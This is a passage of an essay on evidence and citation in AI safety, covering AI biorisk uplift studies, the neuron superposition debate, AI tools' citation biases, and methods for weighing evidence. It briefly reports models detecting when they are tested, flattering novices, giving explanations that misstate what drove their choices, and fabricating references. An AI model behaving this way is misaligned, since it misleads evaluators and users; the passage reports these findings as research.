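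This is much better evidence than the student experiment, because it had a control group and measured practical success instead of answers on a screen. But it can't rule out a modest benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each completed the core tasks, so even a doubling of the success rate could easily have looked like chance. The result is also specific to mid-2025 models.

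Other tests give more reason for concern. In 2025, an OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a SecureBio test designed to measure practical troubleshooting. In company tests that Transformer describes, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, omitting detail and giving poor strategic advice. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices.

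The companies' assessments have changed as well. In December 2025, OpenAI described one of its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model in early 2026, but was unsure what its test results meant for real attacks. Real attacks are so rare that nobody has good data on whether lack of knowledge is what prevents them. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

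By early 2026, the concern had stronger evidence behind it than the sources first cited for it had provided, at least for people who already have some expertise. The narrower claim that chatbots give untrained people substantial practical help had failed its best test so far, a trial comparing people with and without access to AI. Neither finding settles whether developers should release model weights, because the trial did not compare open models with closed ones.

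The 2023 policy paper could therefore be right about future models even though its references did little to support it. Rejecting the concern because of the audit would be a similar mistake to accepting it because of the long reference list.

### Why researchers thought neurons mix concepts

A neuron in a language model is a unit that calculates one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the model's running calculation. If each neuron represented one recognisable concept, researchers could work out what a model was doing by seeing which neurons were active.

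Most researchers explained this apparent failure by what is called superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do this by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons must represent three concepts. The network could use the combinations (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which point to the corners of a triangle.

We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's combination and adding the results. If only the first concept is present, the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If the second and third concepts appear together, each measures only ½, so the scheme works best when concepts rarely coincide. The first neuron is involved in all three concepts, so its activation is hard to interpret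 alone.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small artificial networks can learn superposition. This made it a plausible explanation for confusing neurons in larger models, but toy networks can't show how common it is in those models.

Researchers had other evidence from real networks. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cited this neuron as evidence that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding". In the small language model it examined, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a scale of how well a person could explain it. A 2023 OpenAI project used automated methods and found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on the most generous measure.

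Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly. They trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to break the network's activity into a larger set of features that would be easier to understand.

### The case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and helped discover some of the early examples, has since changed his mind. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the main evidence. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company.

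Part of Cammarata's case concerns a circuit, or group of connected neurons, that he and Chris Olah found in the image classifier in 2019. A feature that detected cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature among unrelated concepts so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does. This circuit had introduced many readers to the idea of superposition, but he knows of no published circuit in which a feature is stored and recovered this way.

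He also retrained the image classifier with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version. If the network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, improving its design without adding neurons should not have helped so much.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many poles that appeared to mix several ideas had developed step by step from one. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

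Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations matter. Splitting neurons into poles also affects the comparison with earlier work. If a neuron's positive and negative activations did two unrelated jobs, it would count as two clean poles, but someone who judged whole neurons might call it mixed.

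The following month, his colleagues reported more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in another Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

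In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) took a different approach, examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it made the model more likely to produce the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

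Earlier researchers correctly found that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but this result suggests that their observation could still mislead, because the response may have one simple purpose. The 1% figure, which measures mixed outputs, is not an update of the 1.7% figure from 2023, which measures how well automated explanations worked.

Single neurons also have some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, although usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods could. This is indirect support for Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can be useful without having only one meaning.

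### Evidence, repetition and the speed of the challenge

The older view had support from a theory, measurements of real networks and several striking examples, so it did not spread by repetition alone. Some of those measurements came from small models and early tools, which may have made neurons look more confusing than they are.

Repetition probably made the view seem more certain and more general. Shone and Dunlap cite four works from 2020 to 2023 for the observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One is the paper on toy networks, and Olah co-wrote at least two of the others, so the four are not fully independent. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic also generalized from "many" mixed neurons to neurons as a whole.

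Other authors were more careful. A paper on the model Claude 3 Sonnet in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online research articles, described superposition as a hypothesis and accurately cited the toy-model paper as an introduction to it. A claim-specific citation network could show whether later papers kept the word "hypothesis".

Researchers never stopped questioning the view. Tigges and colleagues list papers from 2021, 2022 and 2024 that treated neurons as meaningful units. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could describe a model's workings about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Direct challenges to the view grew stronger within about three to four years of the toy-model paper, while β amyloid theorists could ignore contrary results for more than a decade.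 Anyone with an open model can test its neurons, which costs much less than a new study of patients.

Criticism of the new view came even faster. On 14 November 2026, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire had used. Safety researchers want to explain unexpected behaviour, so a method that works on ordinary text may fail where they need it most, such as on nonsense or attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

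Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that Goodfire's figures on switching off neurons came from a single model. That model sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons, but it also has a group that is always active, which the test left untouched. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

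inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear meaning, a person could not follow them all.

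Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, she expects superposition in the residual stream, the running calculation that a model's layers share, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. If she is right, the theory was sound but researchers applied it to the wrong part of the model.

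The evidence from late 2026 makes it likely that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers thought in 2023, but it doesn't establish that the older view was wrong about the models they studied then. Much of the new evidence comes from one company, and its 90% figure is preliminary. inneratom-ai plans to test that figure by labelling neurons independently. Applying the 2023 methods and the new ones to the same neurons, in both old and recent models, would also help show how much of the change came from better tools and how much from different models.

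## AI systems that choose and describe sources

People can now ask AI tools to summarise the evidence on open-weight models or single neurons. A tool can favour popular papers when it recalls them from training, when a search engine ranks them, when it chooses among the results, and when it describes the papers it chose. Researchers have tested all four steps, but they have mostly measured which papers a model picks or how it describes them, not whether those papers are right.

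### Papers recalled from training

A language model that answers without searching can draw only on its training data, where famous papers appear more often. Algaba and colleagues (2025) asked models to suggest references and found that the suggestions showed the same biases as human citations, but more strongly. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) summarises the result as a strong preference for highly cited and recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues.

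Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four fields, including AI, and checked 69,557 references against three databases. The real papers each model cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model. The median paper in those fields had 50 to 100.

This comparison makes the models look more biased than they are, because human authors also cite papers that are much more popular than the typical one. Reference lists include a paper with 500 citations 500 times and leave out uncited papers entirely. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring the models against human authors. They removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to write replacements with real references. The works that the human authors had cited averaged 322 to 670 citations, depending on the purpose of the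 citation. The models' choices generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the humans' choices for the same purpose.

The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, which dispute a work or set it against other findings. Two of the models chose less-cited papers here than the human authors did. According to the study's abstract, the preferences for popular and for older papers are both strongest in contrasting citations, but the results show this only for older papers.

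Models also invent references. Naser counted 11–57% of references as fabricated, depending on the model. Many of these closely resembled real papers, and a looser matching rule lowered the range to 9–24%. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | References counted as fabricated | Median citations of the real papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 743 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 1,036 |
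| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 49% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 362 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 359 |

GPT-5-mini fabricated far fewer references than its predecessor but cited more popular papers, while Claude Haiku changed in the opposite direction. A model may be able to avoid mistakes by citing famous papers, which it has memorized best. Deleting fabricated references could also favor famous papers. All ten models fabricated more when Naser asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, so the references that remain will tend to be older and better known.

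*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a poor test of whether models favour highly cited papers when recalling literature. The researchers asked models for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI and discarded any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations. They compared the recommendations with their own list of important work, which they had compiled partly by sorting papers by citations. They write in the abstract that the models tended to recommend highly cited papers, but in their results the recommended papers averaged fewer citations than those on the list.

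### Search results and early finds

Many AI research tools search a database for candidate papers, then use a language model to filter or rank them. These tools inherit any preference built into the search, such as the weight Google Scholar and OpenAlex give to citations. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perplexity, Elicit and Semantic Scholar's AI features rank papers by title, abstract and details such as venue, without using the full text. A serious flaw that appears only in the methods section would therefore not lower a paper's rank.

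Ranking highly cited papers higher may not help a tool choose the sources a human reviewer would. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested a system that tries to find the sources review papers cite. Adding citation counts or publication dates to its ranking generally made it less accurate. This suggests that, among papers on similar topics, the reviewers had no strong preference for highly cited ones, but it doesn't show that they chose the most reliable ones.

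The order of search results matters more when an AI system runs several searches in a row, as a deep research agent does. The agent reads some of what it finds and writes a report with references. If the first paper it reads supports a claim, it may search for similar papers and stop before it finds any opposing evidence.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 questions from medical systematic reviews and 3,169 candidate studies. They scored the evidence in each study from −1 to +1, the same range as the verdict S. Two language models then searched for four rounds, with either the supporting or the opposing studies listed first.

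Changing the order shifted the average score of the studies the models read by about 0.24. For comparison, if ten papers are weighted equally, moving one to the other side changes S by 0.2. An agent could describe every study it read accurately and still give a misleading account of the evidence.

Xiao and colleagues did not rank studies by citations. A citation ranking would have the same effect only if the most cited studies mostly favoured one side, as they did for β amyloid. The two models were also small, and a stronger agent might search harder for opposing evidence.

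### When models can see a paper's popularity

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) repeated the music website experiment with AI agents and economics papers. Each of 1,000 agents read the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that one leading journal published in 2025, then listed those it would read in full. Half the agents also saw how many earlier agents in their group had chosen each paper.

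Agents that could see the counts chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for the others. Together they chose 73 different papers instead of 90. The papers' overall ranking was almost the same in both conditions (a correlation of 0.95), so the counts mostly strengthened preferences the agents already had. But chance also mattered. If a paper happened to be 10 percentage points more popular than expected among a group's first ten agents, its later advantage was about 3 points when agents could see the counts and 0.2 when they couldn't.

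In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers a head start of five selections. Agents then chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for papers without the head start. Because the head start was random, it can't have reflected quality. But five selections are a large lead in a group of ten agents, so a small difference in real citation counts might matter much less. The agents were also choosing what to read, and might have judged the papers differently after reading them.

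Real papers also have other signs of status. Jinadu and colleagues gave eight models 250 research questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked them to pick the best one. The researchers then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between high-status and low-status papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed 39% of the time.

Some of those changes were probably random, because the models ran on their default settings, which can give different answers to the same prompt. But random variation alone would not cause the drop in high-status papers' share of recommendations, from 52% with their real details to 33% with low-status details. These papers made up 30% of the candidates. Low-status papers made up 20% of the candidates, and their share of recommendations rose from 12% with their real details to 20% with high-status details. The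 models therefore seem to have relied on both content and status, whose effects roughly cancelled out when the details were swapped.

Simply inflating a paper's record had much less effect. Models chose papers with inflated records 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance.

In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues estimated how much each sign of status mattered. The venue had the most influence of any single sign, at 35% of the total. Measures based on citations had about 62% altogether, with 14% from the paper's own citation count and 48% from the authors' h-indices, which are calculated from the citations to their papers.

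The models' explanations were a poor guide to how much the papers' details affected their recommendations. When the researchers told the models to ignore prestige, the share of explanations mentioning it fell from 32% to 8%, but the share of recommendations that changed when the papers' details were swapped fell only from 44% to 31%.

### When citation counts are hidden

Models still cite some papers more often than others when citation counts are hidden. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, a model was given 30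 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

If the models had chosen at random, the most cited tenth of the papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. This is above 10% because some papers would be cited more than others by chance. The actual share was between 23% and 30%, depending on the model.

Every model also left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, even though each paper appeared about 30 times. If the choice were random, a paper would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being cited each time it appeared, and the chance of it never being cited would be (2/3)³⁰, or about 5 in a million.

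The team moved titles and abstracts between records and had models paraphrase them to find out what the models were responding to. GPT-5 mini continued to prefer the same content when it was moved to another record or paraphrased. All the models tended to favour papers about core methods over papers about applications. If they did the same in AI safety, they might choose the paper that introduced a well-known method over one that tested it in a particular setting.

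It is unclear whether this preference comes from popularity. The models may have learned what highly cited papers are about, or they may share criteria for what a review should include. Hiding the citation counts can't separate these explanations, since a model may be able to predict the counts. Some developers test for this ability. For example, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) gives a model the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and asks which has more citations.

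Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the sets of papers, and their choices looked random. The most cited tenth of papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance in this smaller sample. But one expert completed 41 of the 53 sets, and rushed experts would also make choices that looked random. The comparison is good evidence that the models are unusually consistent but weak evidence that the models choose badly.

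The study covered a single topic, and the models' preferences had an effect only when they were limited to ten citations. Without that limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the concentration disappeared. Most syntheses have limited space, although a long report may have room for nearly all the evidence on a narrow claim.

Alemohammad and colleagues also added the models' own papers to the pool over several rounds, until these outnumbered the real papers by about ten to one. By the end, the models cited a real paper 63% of the time they saw it, up from 33% at the start. Real papers still received only 16% of all citations, because they made up so little of the pool.

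### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

A careful user might ask several models the same question and trust the papers they all cite. This is a good way to catch fabricated references because models rarely invent the same paper independently. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models cited.

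Agreement says much less about whether a paper is right, or whether it is the best evidence. In the study by Alemohammad and colleagues, the correlation between two models' preferences averaged 0.65, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. If a shared preference is mistaken, asking more models will mostly repeat the mistake. By the formula for correlated sources, eleven models with a correlation of 0.65 are worth

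11 / (1 + 10 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

independent models. That figure assumes that the preferences are errors. If the models agree because they all recognise good papers, their agreement is more informative, but a user who sees only the reference lists can't tell which is the case.

The team also looked for the mixture of models that would spread citations most evenly. The best mixture used only the three models that concentrated citations least, and it still had about 55% of the average model's excess concentration. The best single model had about 60%, and an equal mixture of all eleven had 72%.

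### How models describe what they cite

A synthesis can also mislead by leaving out disagreement. Liu and colleagues used their replacement sentences to compare the tone of human and AI citations. A separate model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. Contrasting citations made up 19% of the human sentences and between 11% and 17% of the models' sentences. Where the human sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one between 12% and 31% of the time. The reverse happened between 4% and 8% of the time.

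One paper originally stated that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different source and wrote that language models can show such abilities, which would give readers nearly the opposite impression.

Human authors wrote about as many supporting citations (21%) as contrasting ones (19%). Of GPT-5.1's citations, 41% were supporting and 14% were contrasting. The balance, calculated in the same way as S and without neutral mentions, is +0.05 for human authors and about +0.49 for GPT-5.1. These figures combine citations about thousands of different claims, so they describe tone and don't measure the evidence for any one claim.

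Three people who classified a sample of the sentences also found GPT-5.1's more supportive than the originals, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge. In a sample where a third of the human citations were contrasting, about 10% of GPT-5.1's were contrasting, whether or not it could search the web.

But the models had to guess a missing sentence from the text around it, without seeing the original sentence or the work it cited. When they replaced criticism with support, they usually weren't misrepresenting a source they had read. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask other researchers to fill the same gaps, and people who had to guess might have written blander sentences too. The "contrasting" category also includes comparisons with rival methods, which are not always criticism. The results are better evidence that models fail to mention disagreement unprompted than that they distort it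 when they find it.

The same study found that 7% to 10% of human citations were to the authors' own work or that of a direct co-author, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% of the models' citations. This could be a benefit in AI safety, where a few overlapping groups may produce most of the papers on a claim, because a tool that cites work from outside an author's circle could find more independent evidence. However, researchers within that circle may be the experts on the claim. Liu and colleagues could also place only about a quarter of the human citations in their co-author network. Models that send everyone to the same famous papers would also make the literature as a whole less varied, even if each author cited fewer co-authors.

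### Retracted and disputed papers

AI systems often fail to recognize retracted papers, even though a retraction is the clearest warning a journal can give. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. A test of 34,070 sound articles produced only 28 false reports of retraction.

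Models that assess a paper's quality can miss retractions too. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other problems.

A model's training data can't include later retractions, so it has to search for them. Some tools that search do better than models that don't, but none is reliable. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 8 correct, while SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus had no fully correct results. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to a copy of its article on beSpacific, Elicit referred to 5 of them, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. These large differences suggest that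 a tool's design affects how well it handles retracted papers.

The wording of a question can also affect which papers AI tools retrieve. In Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, a librarian turned the title of a retracted paper on mentoring into a question, and research tools retrieved and summarised the paper. A question that closely matches a paper's title is likely to find it, so this test gives little evidence of how often the tools would use the paper otherwise. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots were unreliable at picking retracted papers out of a list, and gave different results when researchers repeated the same prompt.

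Disputed papers are probably harder for AI tools to handle, because most have no official label. A tool that checked every retraction notice would have missed both the weak references that a blogger exposed in the 2023 policy paper on open-weight models and the forum debate about what the power-seeking theorems prove. A tool has to search for such criticism and match it to the claim it concerns.

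### AI safety topics and newer models

Only one of these tests, the study by Jinadu and colleagues, included a topic from AI safety. Exchanging the papers' status changed 27% of recommendations on that topic, "LLM Alignment", compared with 39% across all 25 topics. This was the second-lowest figure for any topic, so there is no sign here that models rely on prestige more in AI safety than elsewhere, though each topic had only ten questions. All the candidates also came from an academic database, so the test can't show how models treat a forum post that contradicts a conference paper.

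The strong influence of venue could still be a problem for AI safety, because the field relies on preprints. Jinadu and colleagues gave preprints the lowest prestige score on their scale. If research tools choose sources the way the small models in the pilot did, they will tend to pass over accurate and inaccurate preprints alike, which would hide some corrections as well as some errors.

All the models named in these studies are older than the leading models of December 2026. Chupilkin's study included one of the most recent, GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu and colleagues included much older ones, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Naser's audit covered mainly small or inexpensive models.

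We can't predict how current models will behave from earlier improvements. When Jinadu and colleagues swapped the papers' status, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their recommendations less than the small open models did. In the test with hidden citation counts, however, the lightest and oldest models came closest to choosing papers evenly, and stronger models tended to concentrate their choices on fewer papers. Newer models may therefore be less influenced by a paper's prestige but still choose more of the same papers as one another.

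## Safeguards and the evidence for them

People can stop weighting papers by citations and still use citations to find them. A researcher who finds a paper because it is famous can still read it and reject it. But if the citation count sets the paper's weight in the conclusion, finding a flaw won't reduce that weight.

### Using citations to find sources

Citation links are often the quickest way to find criticism of a study. A replication almost always cites the study it repeats, so it appears in a database's list of works that cite the study, even if nobody else has mentioned the replication. For AI safety papers, a reviewer should also search the forums for the paper's title, because citation databases miss most forum posts.

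Following references backwards is riskier, because it finds only what earlier authors chose to cite. Vassar and colleagues report that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for medical reviewers, warns against this bias, yet reviewers had searched reference lists for 36 of the 37 Cochrane reviews in the sample. Vassar and colleagues recommend that reviewers state which studies they found this way and recalculate the result without them. This takes little work if the reviewers have recorded how they found each study. A changed result would show that the conclusion depends on other authors' citing habits, but the extra studies might still be good studies the database search missed.

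Citation counts are a reasonable filter for someone who has one afternoon to learn about a topic. The most cited papers introduce the main positions and the standard methods. The reader could then spend part of the afternoon on ten randomly chosen papers on the same question with few or no citations. If 30% of such papers reach a different conclusion from the most cited ones, the chance that a sample of ten includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

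### Tracing claims and merging papers

To trace a claim, a reviewer follows each citation until it reaches data, a proof or a dead end. The reviewer then groups the papers that rest on the same data and counts each group once.

Suppose eight papers discuss whether a monitoring method can detect when a language model is lying. Five of them rest on one experiment.

| Paper | Evidence | Finding | Citations |
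|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Experiment A | Supports | 300 |
| Company report on the same results | Experiment A | Supports | 120 |
| Reanalysis of the released data | Experiment A | Supports | 80 |
| Survey paper that repeats the finding | Experiment A | Supports | 60 |
| Forum post that first announced it | Experiment A | Supports | 40 |
| Paper by a second team | Experiment B | Opposes | 50 |
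| Paper by a third team | Experiment C | Opposes | 30 |
| Paper by a fourth team | Experiment D | Opposes | 20 |

With one vote per paper, the verdict S is (5 − 3)/8, or +0.25. After merging, one experiment supports the claim and three oppose it, so S is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.50.

Merging does not help much if the reviewer still weights by citations. The citation-weighted verdict across the eight papers is (600 − 100)/700, or +0.71. It stays the same if the merged group keeps all 600 citations, and falls only to +0.50 if the group keeps just the conference paper's 300.

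A fair objection to merging is that independence is hard to judge. The reanalysis might have corrected a mistake in the original statistics, so it may deserve some weight of its own. The second and third teams might have tested the same language model and been misled by the same quirk.

A reviewer can often reach a conclusion without settling such questions. If the errors of the five related papers have correlation ρ, they are worth w = 5/(1 + 4ρ) independent papers. Treating the other three as independent, the verdict is

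S = (w − 3) / (w + 3)

The verdict is positive only if w is above 3, which requires ρ to be below about 0.17. Papers that use the same data almost certainly share more of their errors than that, so the reviewer can reject the positive verdict without knowing ρ exactly. If the second and third teams' papers count as one source and the five related papers as another, the verdict is −0.33 instead of −0.50. When a plausible change in the grouping would reverse the verdict, the reviewer should report both results.

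Tracing citations has exposed weak support for several claims, including the irrigation statistics and the tank story, but nobody tested whether reviewers who traced citations were more accurate than those who did not. Tracing is also slow, as Greenberg's mapping of a single belief showed, so it makes most sense to trace only the few claims a conclusion depends on.

### Grading studies by their design

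Counting each experiment once gives careful and careless experiments equal weight. If experiment A was much better than the other three, the merged verdict of −0.50 could be badly wrong. Medical reviewers deal with this by grading studies on how well researchers carried them out.

Reviewers for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, first publish a protocol with their question, search methods and criteria for including studies. Publishing it in advance makes it harder to drop unwelcome results later. They then judge each study's risk of bias by asking, for example, whether patients were assigned to the treatment at random.

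Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, a rating system that does not take citation counts into account. It rates the certainty of all the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials usually starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials have a high risk of bias, give inconsistent or imprecise results, address the question only indirectly or show signs of publication bias.

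Reviewers could ask similar questions about AI experiments.

| Problem | Question about a drug trial | Question about an AI experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair comparison | Did chance decide who got the drug? | Did a similar group do the task without the AI system? |
| Biased scoring | Did assessors know who got the drug? | Did the people or models scoring the answers know which system wrote them? |
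| Missing results | Did many patients drop out? | Did the team discard refusals or failed runs? |
| Selective reporting | Did the team report the outcomes it had planned to measure? | Did the team report every prompt, model and setting it tried? |
| Indirect evidence | Were the patients like those the claim is about? | Does the claim cover models or situations that the team did not test? |
| Contaminated test | – | Had the model seen the test in training, or could it tell that it was a test? |

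The student experiment on chatbots and biological threats fails the first question, but the later laboratory trial with novices passes. Citation counts would not show this difference.

Grading papers takes expertise and time, and reviewers will disagree about borderline cases. Nobody has yet shown that AI safety papers with better grades are more likely to replicate. Navaie proposes matching the requirements to the stakes. Researchers doing early conceptual work would mainly have to label their conjectures, while a company that used a result to justify releasing a model would have to meet the full standard.

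Theoretical work needs different checks. A correct proof, such as that of a power-seeking theorem, has no risk of bias, but it can be very indirect evidence about real systems. A reviewer should check the proof and then check whether each assumption holds for the system in question.

Forecasts are harder still, because nobody can check them until the date arrives. Navaie suggests Roger Cooke's method, in which experts also answer questions with known answers, and those who give more accurate and better calibrated probabilities receive more weight. This is a better basis for weighting than fame, but skill at questions that can be checked may not carry over to forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe. By medical standards, most evidence about such a catastrophe would probably rate as very low in certainty. Readers could easily mistake that rating for a finding that the risk is low.

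### If weak papers count equally

Defenders of citation weighting can argue that ignoring citations gives too much influence to weak papers. Suppose 20 studies estimate the same quantity with independent errors. Four are careful, with an error variance of 1, and 16 are weak, with an error variance of 25. The table shows the variance of the combined estimate under different weights.

| Weighting | Variance of the result |
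|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.0 |
| Ten times the weight for the four careful studies | 0.26 |
| Ten times the weight for four studies chosen at random | 2.7 on average |
| Only the four careful studies | 0.25 |

Citation weighting is about four times better than equal weighting if careful studies have ten times as many citations as weak ones, but more than twice as bad if citations are unrelated to how careful a study is. The studies of citation bias that Duyx and colleagues reviewed found no relation between quality and citations, so the second case may be more realistic, at least in medicine.

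A reviewer who can identify the careful studies gets nearly all the possible benefit without assuming that citations track quality. A reviewer who can't, perhaps because the work is too technical, has a better argument for using citations, but could still limit how much any one paper counts and publish the unweighted result alongside the weighted one.

### Recording claims and types of citation

If authors recorded why they cited each source, reviewers would not have to work it out themselves. Shotton (2010), in *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, offers a machine-readable vocabulary of 23 relationships. Five are negative, including "refutes" and "disagrees with". Others record that two papers share authors or that one uses the other's data, and a program could use these to find papers that may need merging. The vocabulary also covers blog posts, so authors could use it to record some of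 the criticism that most citation databases miss.

The accuracy of these labels depends on the people who apply them. Researchers who cited Leclerc and colleagues' mostly negative results on β amyloid as confirmation would presumably have chosen the label "confirms", and a computer would then have processed the mistaken label as valid data.

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, propose recording the evidence for a claim along with the claim itself. In its simplest form, a micropublication is a statement and the name of whoever made it. A fuller one also links to the data, the methods and any challenges to the statement. For example, it could show that a claim about β amyloid rests on a particular set of biopsies and that another laboratory's biopsies contradict it.

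Clark and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with the claim that mosquitoes transmit malaria. Nobody needs to see the evidence for that today, but in the late nineteenth century it was an open question, and scientists would have had no reason to believe the claim without support. Much of AI safety is still at the stage where readers need to see the evidence.

Few people have used such formats. According to Clark and colleagues, an earlier experiment with structured abstracts faltered because authors are rewarded for publishing claims and gain little by formalising them. The available software was also poor. Micropublications keep claims in ordinary language to reduce the work, but somebody still has to connect each claim to its evidence. AI tools could now do much of this, though a person would need to check the important links.

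### Services that label contrasting citations

Scite, a commercial service, uses machine learning to label citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, tested it on 324 citations from systematic reviews to retracted pharmacy papers. Scite had labels for only 98. The rest were missing from its database or came from articles whose full text it could not access.

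| Label | Scite | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Bakker et al*, object that the test used different definitions from Scite's. Scite labels a citation as supporting or contrasting only if the citing authors give evidence or a scientific argument. If they only call a paper on vaccines and autism "now-discredited", Scite labels this a mention. Bakker and colleagues counted a citation as contrasting if the reviewers noted a retraction or raised concerns about the research. Rife, Nicholson and their two colleagues all work for the company that owns Scite and hold shares in it.

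Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025) reply in *Authors’ Reply to Rife et al* that they tried to follow Scite's published description. They also point out errors in the company's examples. One involves a paper that does not appear to be retracted, and another confuses the retracted paper with the paper that cites it.

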